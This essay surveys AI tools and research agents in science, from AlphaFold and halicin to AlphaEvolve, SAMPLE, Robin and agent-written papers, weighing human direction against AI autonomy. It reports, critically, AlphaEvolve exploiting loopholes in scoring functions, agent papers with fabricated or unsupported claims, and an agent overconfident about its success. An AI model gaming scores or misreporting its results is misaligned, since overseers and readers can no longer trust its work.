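A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

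Biologists had worked on predicting protein shapes for about fifty years and already had a fair test of success. In the CASP contest, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured and shared over half a century. Google DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

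A predicted protein structure is rarely a discovery by itself. In 2024 a team led by Andrea Pauli in Vienna used AlphaFold to look for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. AlphaFold predicted that a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, forms a complex with two known ones. The team then bred zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 and found that males need it to fertilise eggs. The scientists chose to study fertilisation, decided the prediction was worth testing and designed the test.

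AlphaFold also seems to have led to more laboratory work. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, linked AlphaFold use to an increase of over 40% in the number of new protein structures researchers determine by experiment. These structures also tended to be less similar to known ones. Part of the increase may reflect who adopted AlphaFold, since ambitious laboratories tend to take up new tools early.

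### Halicin

In 2018 James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began looking for new antibiotics with almost no funding. *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team created training data by testing 2,560 drugs and natural products on the bacterium *E. coli*. The team counted the 120 substances that prevented at least 80% of the growth as hits. It then trained a neural network to estimate, from a molecule's structure, the chance that it would be a hit.

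The team used this predictor to rank a library of 6,111 molecules that other researchers had investigated as treatments for human diseases. The team then tested the 99 highest-ranked molecules that were not in the network's training data, and 51 of them worked, compared with two of the 63 lowest-ranked molecules. About 5% of the original collection had been hits, so testing from the top of the list was roughly ten times as productive, although the two collections are not strictly comparable.

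Other antibiotic researchers were at first "intrigued but unimpressed" by the list, Collins recalls in *AI Could Assist in the Quest for New Antibiotics* (Borfitz, 2024), because the model had mostly found existing antibiotics. The team therefore looked for promising molecules that did not resemble existing antibiotics, preferring those with low predicted toxicity that were already under study as drugs. One molecule, a former diabetes drug candidate, met all the criteria, and the team named it halicin.

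Halicin ranked 89th, so the team would have missed it if it had tested only the top 50. Stokes and colleagues compared their predictor with five others, four of which placed halicin between 273rd and 1,987th. The discovery therefore depended heavily on people's decisions about how far down the list to go and what to do when the hits were too familiar. Jonathan Stokes, the paper's lead author, describes such models as "suggestion generation boxes" in the American Society for Microbiology's *Harnessing AI to Revolutionize Antibiotic Discovery*. He picks the best suggestions and tests them. But an agent might have changed the question too, since SAGA, running on autopilot, made similar corrections to its objectives.

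Halicin cured infections in mice, including one with bacteria that resist every standard antibiotic, but it has not become a medicine. The original paper reported that 2 micrograms per millilitre stopped a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. *Halicin*, a 2025 study of drug-resistant bacteria from patients in Morocco, found that stopping them took between 16 and 64 micrograms per millilitre. Chemists are still making and testing variants, as in *Thiazolyl-Methylthio-1,3,4-Thiadiazole Hybrids as Halicin Analogues with Antimicrobial and Antibiofilm Activities* (2026). Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* (2026) reports that antibiotics found with AI are still at the preclinical stage.

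A more independent AI would not obviously have changed this. Collins blames economics, because antibiotics are expensive to develop and sell cheaply in small amounts, so many large companies have given up on them. Making the molecules is another obstacle. In a later project described in Nature, Collins's team used AI to design several million compounds. Filters reduced these to fewer than 5,000, of which only 90 looked feasible to make. The team eventually found a firm that could make 22 of them, and six worked against bacteria. A lack of chemists and money limits progress in this field more than the need for someone to choose between candidates, which counts against the claim that human direction slows science down.

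### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write programs and a fixed score to choose between them. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. With eight features per card, such as colour and shape, and three possible values per feature, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 different cards. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no set.

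The search works as follows.

1. People write a program that builds a collection one card at a time, and leave out the rule for deciding which card to try next.
2. The language model writes a version of that rule.
3. A computer runs the program, checks that the collection is valid and counts the cards.
4. High-scoring rules go into the model's next prompt, and it tries to improve on them.

The largest previously known collection had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. Most of the rules the model wrote were useless, but this did little harm because the computer could reject them quickly and with certainty.

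The mathematicians also learned from reading the programs. In a closely related problem, they noticed an unexpected symmetry in one of FunSearch's solutions. When they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, it found better ones.

AlphaEvolve, its successor from 2025, can rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications, so applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. The gain grows with matrix size if a program applies AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly, because the number of multiplications for matrices with n rows then grows roughly as n^2.793, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's.

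In November 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors reported trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. It also exploited flaws in the scoring functions, much as Eurisko exploited the rules of its war game. For example, if a scoring function checked a condition only at certain points, AlphaEvolve might find a solution that met the condition at those points but violated it between them, and people then had to fix the function.

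AlphaEvolve can repeat its loop thousands of times without help, building on whatever works. It cannot change its aim, because the scoring function is outside the code it can rewrite.

### SAMPLE

SAMPLE runs a similar loop in a physical laboratory. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024), in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, used it to look for more heat-tolerant versions of a sugar-cutting enzyme. They supplied 34 gene fragments, which robots could join to make 1,352 different enzymes. The robots could build a gene, make the enzyme and measure its heat tolerance in about nine hours.

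SAMPLE uses a Gaussian process to choose experiments. This standard statistical model predicts an untested enzyme's heat tolerance from the results for similar enzymes. It also estimates a margin of uncertainty and the chance that the enzyme works at all. SAMPLE adds the margin to the prediction and multiplies the total by that chance.

Suppose enzyme A should tolerate 10 degrees more than some baseline, give or take 2 degrees, and has a 90% chance of working. Its score is (10 + 2) × 0.9 = 10.8. Enzyme B should tolerate 8 degrees more, give or take 8, and has an 80% chance of working, so its score is (8 + 8) × 0.8 = 12.8. SAMPLE would test B first because B might turn out to be much better. Under this score, unlike under expected information gain, learning matters only as a way to find a better enzyme.

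Rapp and colleagues ran four copies of the system for 20 rounds, with three enzymes per round. All four began with the same six natural enzymes, and all found versions that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher after searching less than 2% of the possibilities. When people retested the best enzyme from each copy by standard methods, the gains were smaller, nearly 10 °C for the top two.

One copy found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7, while another took until round 17. Both followed the same rules, but small errors in measuring the first six enzymes sent their searches in different directions. If they had been human scientists, a historian might well have credited the faster one with better judgement.

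Like Adam, SAMPLE is an agent within a narrow task. It could not switch its goal from heat tolerance to another property, or add to the gene pieces it was given. The best enzymes contained only natural pieces, and the pieces that people had designed by computer mostly failed. Rapp and colleagues concluded that those designs had changed too much at once, and suggested smaller changes for future work. They also say that the greatest barrier to using SAMPLE for another purpose is developing a suitable laboratory test to measure success.

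The 20 rounds took just under six months, including two and a half months of waiting for deliveries. Rapp and colleagues estimate that people would have needed 6 to 12 months. If a scientist had spent an hour choosing the enzymes for each round, that would have added 20 hours, or less than 1%. But if the robots had never stopped, 20 rounds of nine hours would have taken seven and a half days, and waiting for a scientist to approve one round each morning would have stretched that to 20 days. Human decisions would therefore have added little time to this project, but they would add more in a laboratory that ran smoothly.

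### Who made the decisions

| System | Who chose the problem | Measure of success | Human decisions between output and discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Biologists, decades earlier | Agreement with measured structures | Many, including which protein to study, whether to trust the prediction and how to test it |
| The halicin predictor | Collins's group | Whether a compound stops *E. coli* growing | Several, including how many compounds to test and which hits to set aside |
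| FunSearch | Mathematicians | Size of a valid collection | Almost none for the 512 cards; a change to the search in the related problem |
| AlphaEvolve | Mathematicians and engineers | A scoring program that they wrote | Few, mainly checking for loopholes in the score |
| SAMPLE | Rapp and colleagues | Heat tolerance | None during the 20 rounds; retesting the best enzymes afterwards |

FunSearch and SAMPLE needed few human decisions after they started because people had already found a problem whose answers a computer or a robot could score, defined what counted as a candidate, and written the scoring program or developed the laboratory test.

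Tools directed by people can clearly transform work on a well-posed problem, so it is hard to argue that AI must choose its own aims to contribute anything important. But nobody asked any of these systems to choose the next problem, so their success cannot show whether people would choose it better than an agent would.

### Whether directed tools narrow science

Even when people choose the problems, their tools may influence the choice. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this influence in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024). The papers cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study the use of AI rather than its development.

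They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It scored 0.875 against the judgments of human experts, where 1 would mean finding every AI paper and nothing else. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who began in junior roles also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. These differences do not show that AI caused their success, because the analysis counts anyone who has published a paper that uses AI as a user, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of counting as a user, compared with 10% for a scientist with 10 papers. The advantage remained when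 Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the spread of each batch. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that people are concentrating on popular problems instead of building new fields together.

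The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a loss of topics across science as a whole, although the paper's abstract comes close to suggesting such a loss. Some of the difference may come from shared vocabulary, since two abstracts that both mention neural networks might look similar even if one is about earthquakes and the other about tumours.

Hao and colleagues also examined why AI use is concentrated in certain topics. The concentration was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority, but the availability of data seemed to matter a lot. This suggests that people choose problems where their tools will work. The study can't show whether more agentic tools would help, because it has no separate group of agents for comparison. The most common methods in the study are mainly for analysing data, such as neural networks that classify images.

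Bisht and colleagues attribute the narrowing to researchers asking what a tool can do instead of what their field needs. They conclude that an autonomous AI scientist must learn to choose problems without relying on people. But they point out that AI methods depend on numerical measures of success, which push research towards whatever is easy to quantify. An agent trained on such measures could have the same bias, and might follow it more consistently than a person would.

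An agent with a laboratory could collect data on a neglected problem, but people can do that too. Collins's group had no suitable antibiotic dataset, so it made one, although Borfitz reports that the experts it knew thought it was "lunacy" to use so few compounds. Hao and colleagues recommend AI that helps scientists observe and experiment as well as analyse existing data. A useful test would compare projects that reuse existing data with projects that use the same kinds of predictor but have people gather new data. If the second group covered as many topics as research without AI, the narrowing would probably come from how people choose problems, and fixing it would not require giving the tools more agency.

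## Agentic research systems in use

Agentic research systems can now take a project from a research question to a finished paper. Developers have tried this mostly in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. Others have used agents to look for drugs, and OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an experimental model.

### Papers written from start to finish

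The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, does machine learning research. It comes up with an idea, writes and runs the code, plots the results, writes the paper and reviews its own work. People can give it a topic and some starting code, or let it explore without a template.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the system's papers went through blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three average papers would have produced about two acceptances. The result shows that the system can sometimes write a passable workshop paper, though workshops have a lower standard than the main conference.

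Kirgis and colleagues distrust blind review as a test of agents. When NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, gave the same papers to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Agents also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which only 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

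Some developers deliberately keep people in charge. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that helped extend a method for training neural networks. Researchers checked the results thoroughly and edited the manuscript, which a conference on artificial life accepted as a main talk. They call the system a tool and take responsibility for the paper themselves. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, say in *pAI/MSc* that they are not trying to automate the choice of ideas. A person specifies the hypothesis, and the system is meant to reduce "by orders of magnitude" the steering needed to turn it into a draft paper.

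### Two questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a harder test than submitting a paper to a workshop. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not made them public, and gave an agent each team's central question. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answers. The people who graded its papers had spent months on the same problems.

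One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data reaching models that make predictions from tables. The teams worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and computing time for experiments.

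The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. People gave no advice about the research and stepped in three times: to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

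Both teams rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They gave somewhat better marks for originality, 3 and 2 out of 4. One reviewer was interested in an agent's minor finding that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely. Both teams also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

The agents handled those hypotheses badly. The agent working on personas set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on one approach after five. The other agent dropped each of its ideas after a small failed experiment and decided to write a paper reporting that nothing worked. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

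Dropping ideas this way loses good ones because small experiments often miss real effects. If a quick test has a 70% chance of missing a real effect, an agent that gives each idea one quick test will discard seven in ten good ideas. With a larger test that misses only 10% of real effects, it would discard one in ten. The agents could have run larger tests, since each finished with more than half of its model credit unspent.

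The agents also made poor use of good advice. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper acted as a referee, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human reviewers later raised, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to start again with better data.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a run on one of the questions with a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and scaffold failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

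On these two questions, the agents could do the technical work but were bad at directing the research. The experiment does not show whether a person could have rescued the projects by reading the agent's log for an hour each morning and telling it to test an idea properly before dropping it. If that had worked, it would count against the claim that such discoveries require the AI itself to pursue them.

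### A thousand agents on one platform

From August to November 2026, alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers not yet peer reviewed, let agents from 35 laboratories publish there and comment on one another's work. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports that the laboratories chose the models, topics and budgets. Within those limits, the agents searched the literature, formed hypotheses, and wrote and ran code, but did no physical experiments.

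The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes almost a thousand AI agents that produced 936 papers and exchanged almost 9,500 messages in twelve weeks. They treated failed experiments as results worth reporting and publicly withdrew some mistaken claims. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and referees, and the referees reran the experiments as well as reading the text.

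Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent papers by people, without being told which were which. They scored each paper out of 10.

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between conclusions and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

AI judges may favour AI systems' writing style, which puts a caveat after every claim. This bias would inflate the agents' scores, so it could explain their large lead on rigour but not the smaller human lead on novelty and significance.

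The scores for evidence also look too generous. Kiến Thức reports that checking important criticisms by running the code and comparing the data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Cases that attract serious criticism are probably worse than average, but a judge who only reads a paper will miss errors of this kind.

The agents tended to choose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and people then had to search the papers for results that deserved attention. If each paper took three hours to read, 78 papers a week would take 234 hours, or about six people working full time. The time scientists save at the start of a project by letting agents choose its direction can therefore be used up reviewing the results.

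In a smaller trial, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent received general instructions and a sentence or two naming a research area, then chose its own questions and completed five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but low on novelty and generality. The developers' sentence or two about the area noticeably affected the kind of research the agent did.

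### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse applied its Robin system to dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) calls the condition the leading cause of blindness in the developed world.

The project went as follows.

1. People chose the disease.
2. Robin proposed a strategy, which was to help a layer of cells behind the retina to engulf and clear away debris.
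3. Robin selected existing drugs that might do this.
4. People tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory.
5. Robin analysed the data and proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes became more or less active.
6. Robin analysed that experiment too, and suggested that a gene called ABCA1 might explain the effect.

The best-known result was ripasudil, a drug used mainly for glaucoma. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second promising compound, KL001, and credits Robin with all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the main text of the *Nature* paper. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) presents Robin as the first system in biology to join all these steps in one continuous process. Results from cells in a dish may not carry over to patients, though, and ITIF describes the work as a proof of concept.

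Robin directed more of the research than AlphaFold or the halicin predictor did. It chose the strategy and decided what to look at next after seeing the results. But people had to carry out every experiment, so a scientist was present each time the project could have changed direction. She could instead have asked an oracle for a strategy, then a list of drugs, then an explanation of the data. It is unclear what disadvantage this would have had, apart from the time needed to ask good questions. Growing and testing the cells would have taken just as long.

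### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an experimental model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result OpenAI selected took the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computing. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems.

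The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. It also revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or important.

This is close to the exception Yudkowsky made for mathematics, where he thought a superhuman prover would not have to be an agent. People supplied the problems, and the model did not need a goal that lasted longer than a single proof. In that respect, it is more like a very slow oracle than like Robin.

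Some mathematicians object that correct proofs are not enough. In RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report on the flood of AI-written papers, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that mathematics is also about human understanding, which AI sometimes serves very badly. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the University of Arkansas mentions a paper that correctly solved a long-standing problem but seemed slapdash. Terence Tao warns that publishing discoveries in bulk, without context or explanation, could harm the field.

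Their objection bears on who can steer the research. Mathematicians improved on FunSearch's solutions because they could read its programs and notice a symmetry. If they can't follow a proof, they learn that a statement is true but get little help deciding what to ask next. The number of papers makes this worse. Monthly submissions to the archive where mathematicians and physicists post new work almost doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and Buzzard says nobody can look through each day's papers without help from AI.

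### Biology and materials, where checking is slow

A verifier is anything that checks whether a system's answer is right. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a review by Marinka Zitnik and four co-authors (2026), compares verifiers across fields. In mathematics and program search, checking takes almost no time or money, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so an agent has to learn from rare, late and noisy feedback.

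A success rate of 9% is excellent when failures use only computing time. Suppose instead that the electrolyte team had 4,000 ideas, 9% of them good, and that each took a month to make and test. A laboratory that could work on ten at once would need 400 months, or about 33 years, to test them all. The problem is more extreme for the search tool GNoME, which predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Bisht and colleagues note that other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time the predictions were published.

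Choosing the right experiment matters more when experiments are expensive, and agents are weak at this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which a model received a topic and a question and had to suggest hypotheses. Its suggestions moved closer to the true conclusion only as the testers told it more about the experiment. The survey concludes that an agent often doesn't know which experiment would distinguish its hypothesis from the alternatives until people have given it much of the design.

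Agents also have trouble checking results. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce published findings in 12 research areas using each field's own software. The best agent fully reproduced 13 of the 93 findings. Its average partial score was much higher, 59%, because agents often built a plausible model and ran the simulation but failed to show that the result was right.

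Zitnik and her co-authors would have the AI continuously review every hypothesis against the accumulating results and record which result came from which hypothesis, while scientists choose the experiments. This is close to the research cycle in Scientist AI.

How long checking takes also affects whether human-directed tools are too slow. A person who had to approve each candidate in a mathematical search would slow it greatly, because the computer can check thousands while she reads one. When each test takes days or months, as it did for Adam, her decisions add very little time. So letting machines direct the research should usually save much more time in mathematics and computing than in biology and materials science.

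### The case that agents are not built for autonomous discovery

Bisht and colleagues accept that AI can discover things by itself in mathematics. They think the obstacles to this in the natural sciences come from how developers train today's systems, and that larger models and better scaffolds therefore will not remove them.

They begin with the choice of problem and warn of the McNamara fallacy, which is treating whatever is hard to measure as unimportant. When a system is told to maximise an electrolyte's conductivity, someone has already decided that conductivity matters more than how stable the material is in contact with the electrode or whether a factory could make it.

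Published papers also leave out much of what scientists know, so a model trained on them lacks that knowledge. Experienced electrolyte chemists, for example, know which recipes regularly produce unwanted by-products, which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample, and which materials several groups have tried and abandoned without reporting it. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model that learned from unpublished failed attempts beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making a family of crystals.

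Developers then train models on human ratings, which favour familiar answers. Bisht and colleagues found that models from four companies gave similar hypotheses, and they worry that asking several models about electrolytes would bring back the same two or three well-known families. They also argue that most benchmarks reward one correct answer, while research requires a long series of decisions in which each result changes the next question. Some benchmarks do not measure the skill they are named for. In one study, models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images.

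A better scaffold may not make up for these weaknesses. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

Most of this argument applies to oracles as much as to agents. An oracle trained on the same papers would have just as little information about failed recipes and the same bias toward familiar answers. The 2016 study suggests that a predictor with better data can fix part of the problem. The argument supports keeping people involved who have knowledge the model lacks, however the model is built.

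Their claim that current agents have no mechanism for using physical results to revise the models behind their predictions also seems too strong. SAMPLE revised its model after every round, though the model was a simple statistical one and the goal was fixed. Robin also used laboratory results to decide what to propose next, which is at least part of the same process.

Bisht and colleagues still want autonomous AI scientists, and recommend several changes. Developers could train models against scientific simulations, which check answers faster than a laboratory. AI systems could register every hypothesis publicly before testing it, which would stop them from reporting only their successes and would create a record of failures to learn from. The change most relevant to the question of agency is a lasting record of the system's hypotheses and observations, perhaps as a network that gives each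 one a probability. The system would update the probabilities after new results, add hypotheses when it found anomalies, and choose the next experiment by expected information gain.

The description so far could also fit Scientist AI, but Bisht and colleagues want the system's objectives to change as it learns. They argue that a fixed score would lead it to discard an electrolyte that performed worse than predicted instead of investigating why the prediction was wrong. A system that keeps its investigation in memory for months and revises its own aims has more agency than any of the systems in this section, so their criticism of today's agents is partly a demand for more agentic ones.

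A machine can keep the record without having the power to change the objective, though. A chemist could read the record, see that the simulation keeps failing for the same kind of material, and change the objective herself, as Zitnik's division of labour would allow. The machine needs to make that change only if she can't understand the record or can't keep up with it.

### What agents do and what people hand them

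How much of the research loop an agent performs depends on the field.

| Step | Machine learning | Biology (Robin) | Mathematics (OpenAI's model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People set the area or the question; agents that choose a question tend to pick a familiar one | People chose the disease | OpenAI supplied the problems |
| Forming hypotheses | Agents, often with ideas like an expert's first ones | Robin | The model |
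| Choosing experiments | Agents, often with tests too small to settle the matter | Robin | No experiments; the model chose its line of proof |
| Running experiments | Agents | People | No experiments |
| Interpreting or checking results | Agents, with frequent errors | Robin analysed the data | Lean for some proofs, people for the others |
| Revising or stopping | Agents, badly in the two NeurIPS projects | Robin proposed the follow-up | OpenAI withdrew and corrected manuscripts |

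Machine learning is the only one of these fields where agents carry out the whole research process, starting from a question. It is also where the gap between their engineering and their judgement is clearest. In biology and mathematics, people still do work that the agent or model cannot do or that nobody trusts it to do alone.

None of these projects gave skilled people the same model, tools and budget and asked them to steer the work, so none of the successes shows that a discovery needed an agent. Bisht and colleagues cite one controlled study that varied how much people took part. In that study, people and AI working together produced the best scientific work, and quality fell when the AI did everything.

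## Controlled tests of originality and belief revision

People who think an AI scientist must be an agent are often thinking of the ability to come up with an original idea, or to give up a hypothesis when the results go against it. Researchers have tested language models on both abilities.

### The range of models' ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge AI-generated hypotheses for the puzzles in their own papers. The team began with 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, its background and its authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models generated hypotheses from only the puzzle and the background. Each author received five of these to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's own willingness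 to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

Nineteen of the 26 models were ordinary chat models, and their hypotheses for the same paper were very similar. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and their hypotheses varied more. Bao and colleagues could not determine how that variety compared with that of human ideas.

The result fits Byrnes's view that inventing ideas depends on choosing what to think about next, since reasoning models do something like this before they answer. But these models were answering a single question and could not act on the world, so an oracle could have the same advantage. A wide range of ideas may also contain no good ones.

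Asking several models for hypotheses, instead of one, adds little variety. Bisht and colleagues gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and asked each model ten times for new hypotheses that would extend the paper. They measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. For the materials papers, similarity averaged 0.72 between repeated answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

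The test compared models only with one another. Ten materials scientists who had just read the same paper might also suggest much the same next steps.

### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, which are hypotheses that there is no effect, relationship or difference (for example, that grinding an electrolyte powder for longer does not change its conductivity). According to the paper's abstract, no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously, but the results show only that every model proposed them less often than people, who seldom do so themselves. Two of the models were "deep research" agents that could search the web, and they also rarely proposed null hypotheses.

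Bao and colleagues attribute the lack of null hypotheses to journals, which publish few null results, so models see few in training. They also argue that today's models are "optimised to predict, not to wonder", and that AI needs an intrinsic drive towards anomalies and contradictions. Their experiment gives little support for that remedy, because the two agents also produced no null hypotheses, and nobody had asked any of the models for one. A chemist who wanted null hypotheses could ask for them, though we don't know how good the answers would be.

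### What scientists choose from the list

The ratings point to a problem with having scientists choose from an oracle's suggestions. Scientists' willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as much on how probable it seemed as on how novel it seemed. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. A physicist in 1907 might therefore have passed over the equivalence principle in a list of a thousand suggestions. But preferring probable ideas is often sensible, especially in biology, where a failed experiment can be expensive.

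Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the hypotheses by the same criteria as the scientists. None of the models' ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, so letting another model make the choice would not have helped much. This is another reason to be wary of the high marks that AI judges gave the agents' papers on alphaXiv.

Training on the scientists' own ratings worked better. Given two biology hypotheses, a model trained this way picked the one the scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, two people reviewing the same pair of conference papers agree about which is better 61% of the time. A predictor can therefore partly learn a field's current taste, which is roughly what Hughes and colleagues wanted from a proxy observer. Bao and colleagues doubt that it could learn how taste should change as the field progresses.

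### What happens when people carry out the ideas

An idea can seem original when proposed but fail when carried out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They randomly assigned each participant an idea within topics the participant had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each participant spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the projects out of 10 without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had scored the ideas alone in an earlier study.

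| Criterion | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas were initially overrated, but not that they were worse than the experts' ideas.

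The system that Si and colleagues call an agent worked more like a search tool. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises it, the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. It never received experimental results. The people carrying out the ideas could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method, because the study was meant to test the original ideas. Neither they nor the system could fix a weak idea by revising it, although supporters of agents think revision in response to results is much of what agents are for.

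### Giving up a hypothesis

In *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, Ding and Li (2025) gave ChatGPT-4 a simulated molecular genetics laboratory and let it respond to results as it investigated a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Ding explains in an article for emlyon, a French business school, that they wanted to see whether it could form hypotheses, design experiments and revise its ideas without explicit guidance. It made only incremental discoveries, missed anomalies in its results and was overconfident that it had succeeded. According to Bisht and colleagues, the missed anomalies were signs that it should have abandoned a hypothesis. The study tested only one model, now several generations old, in one field.

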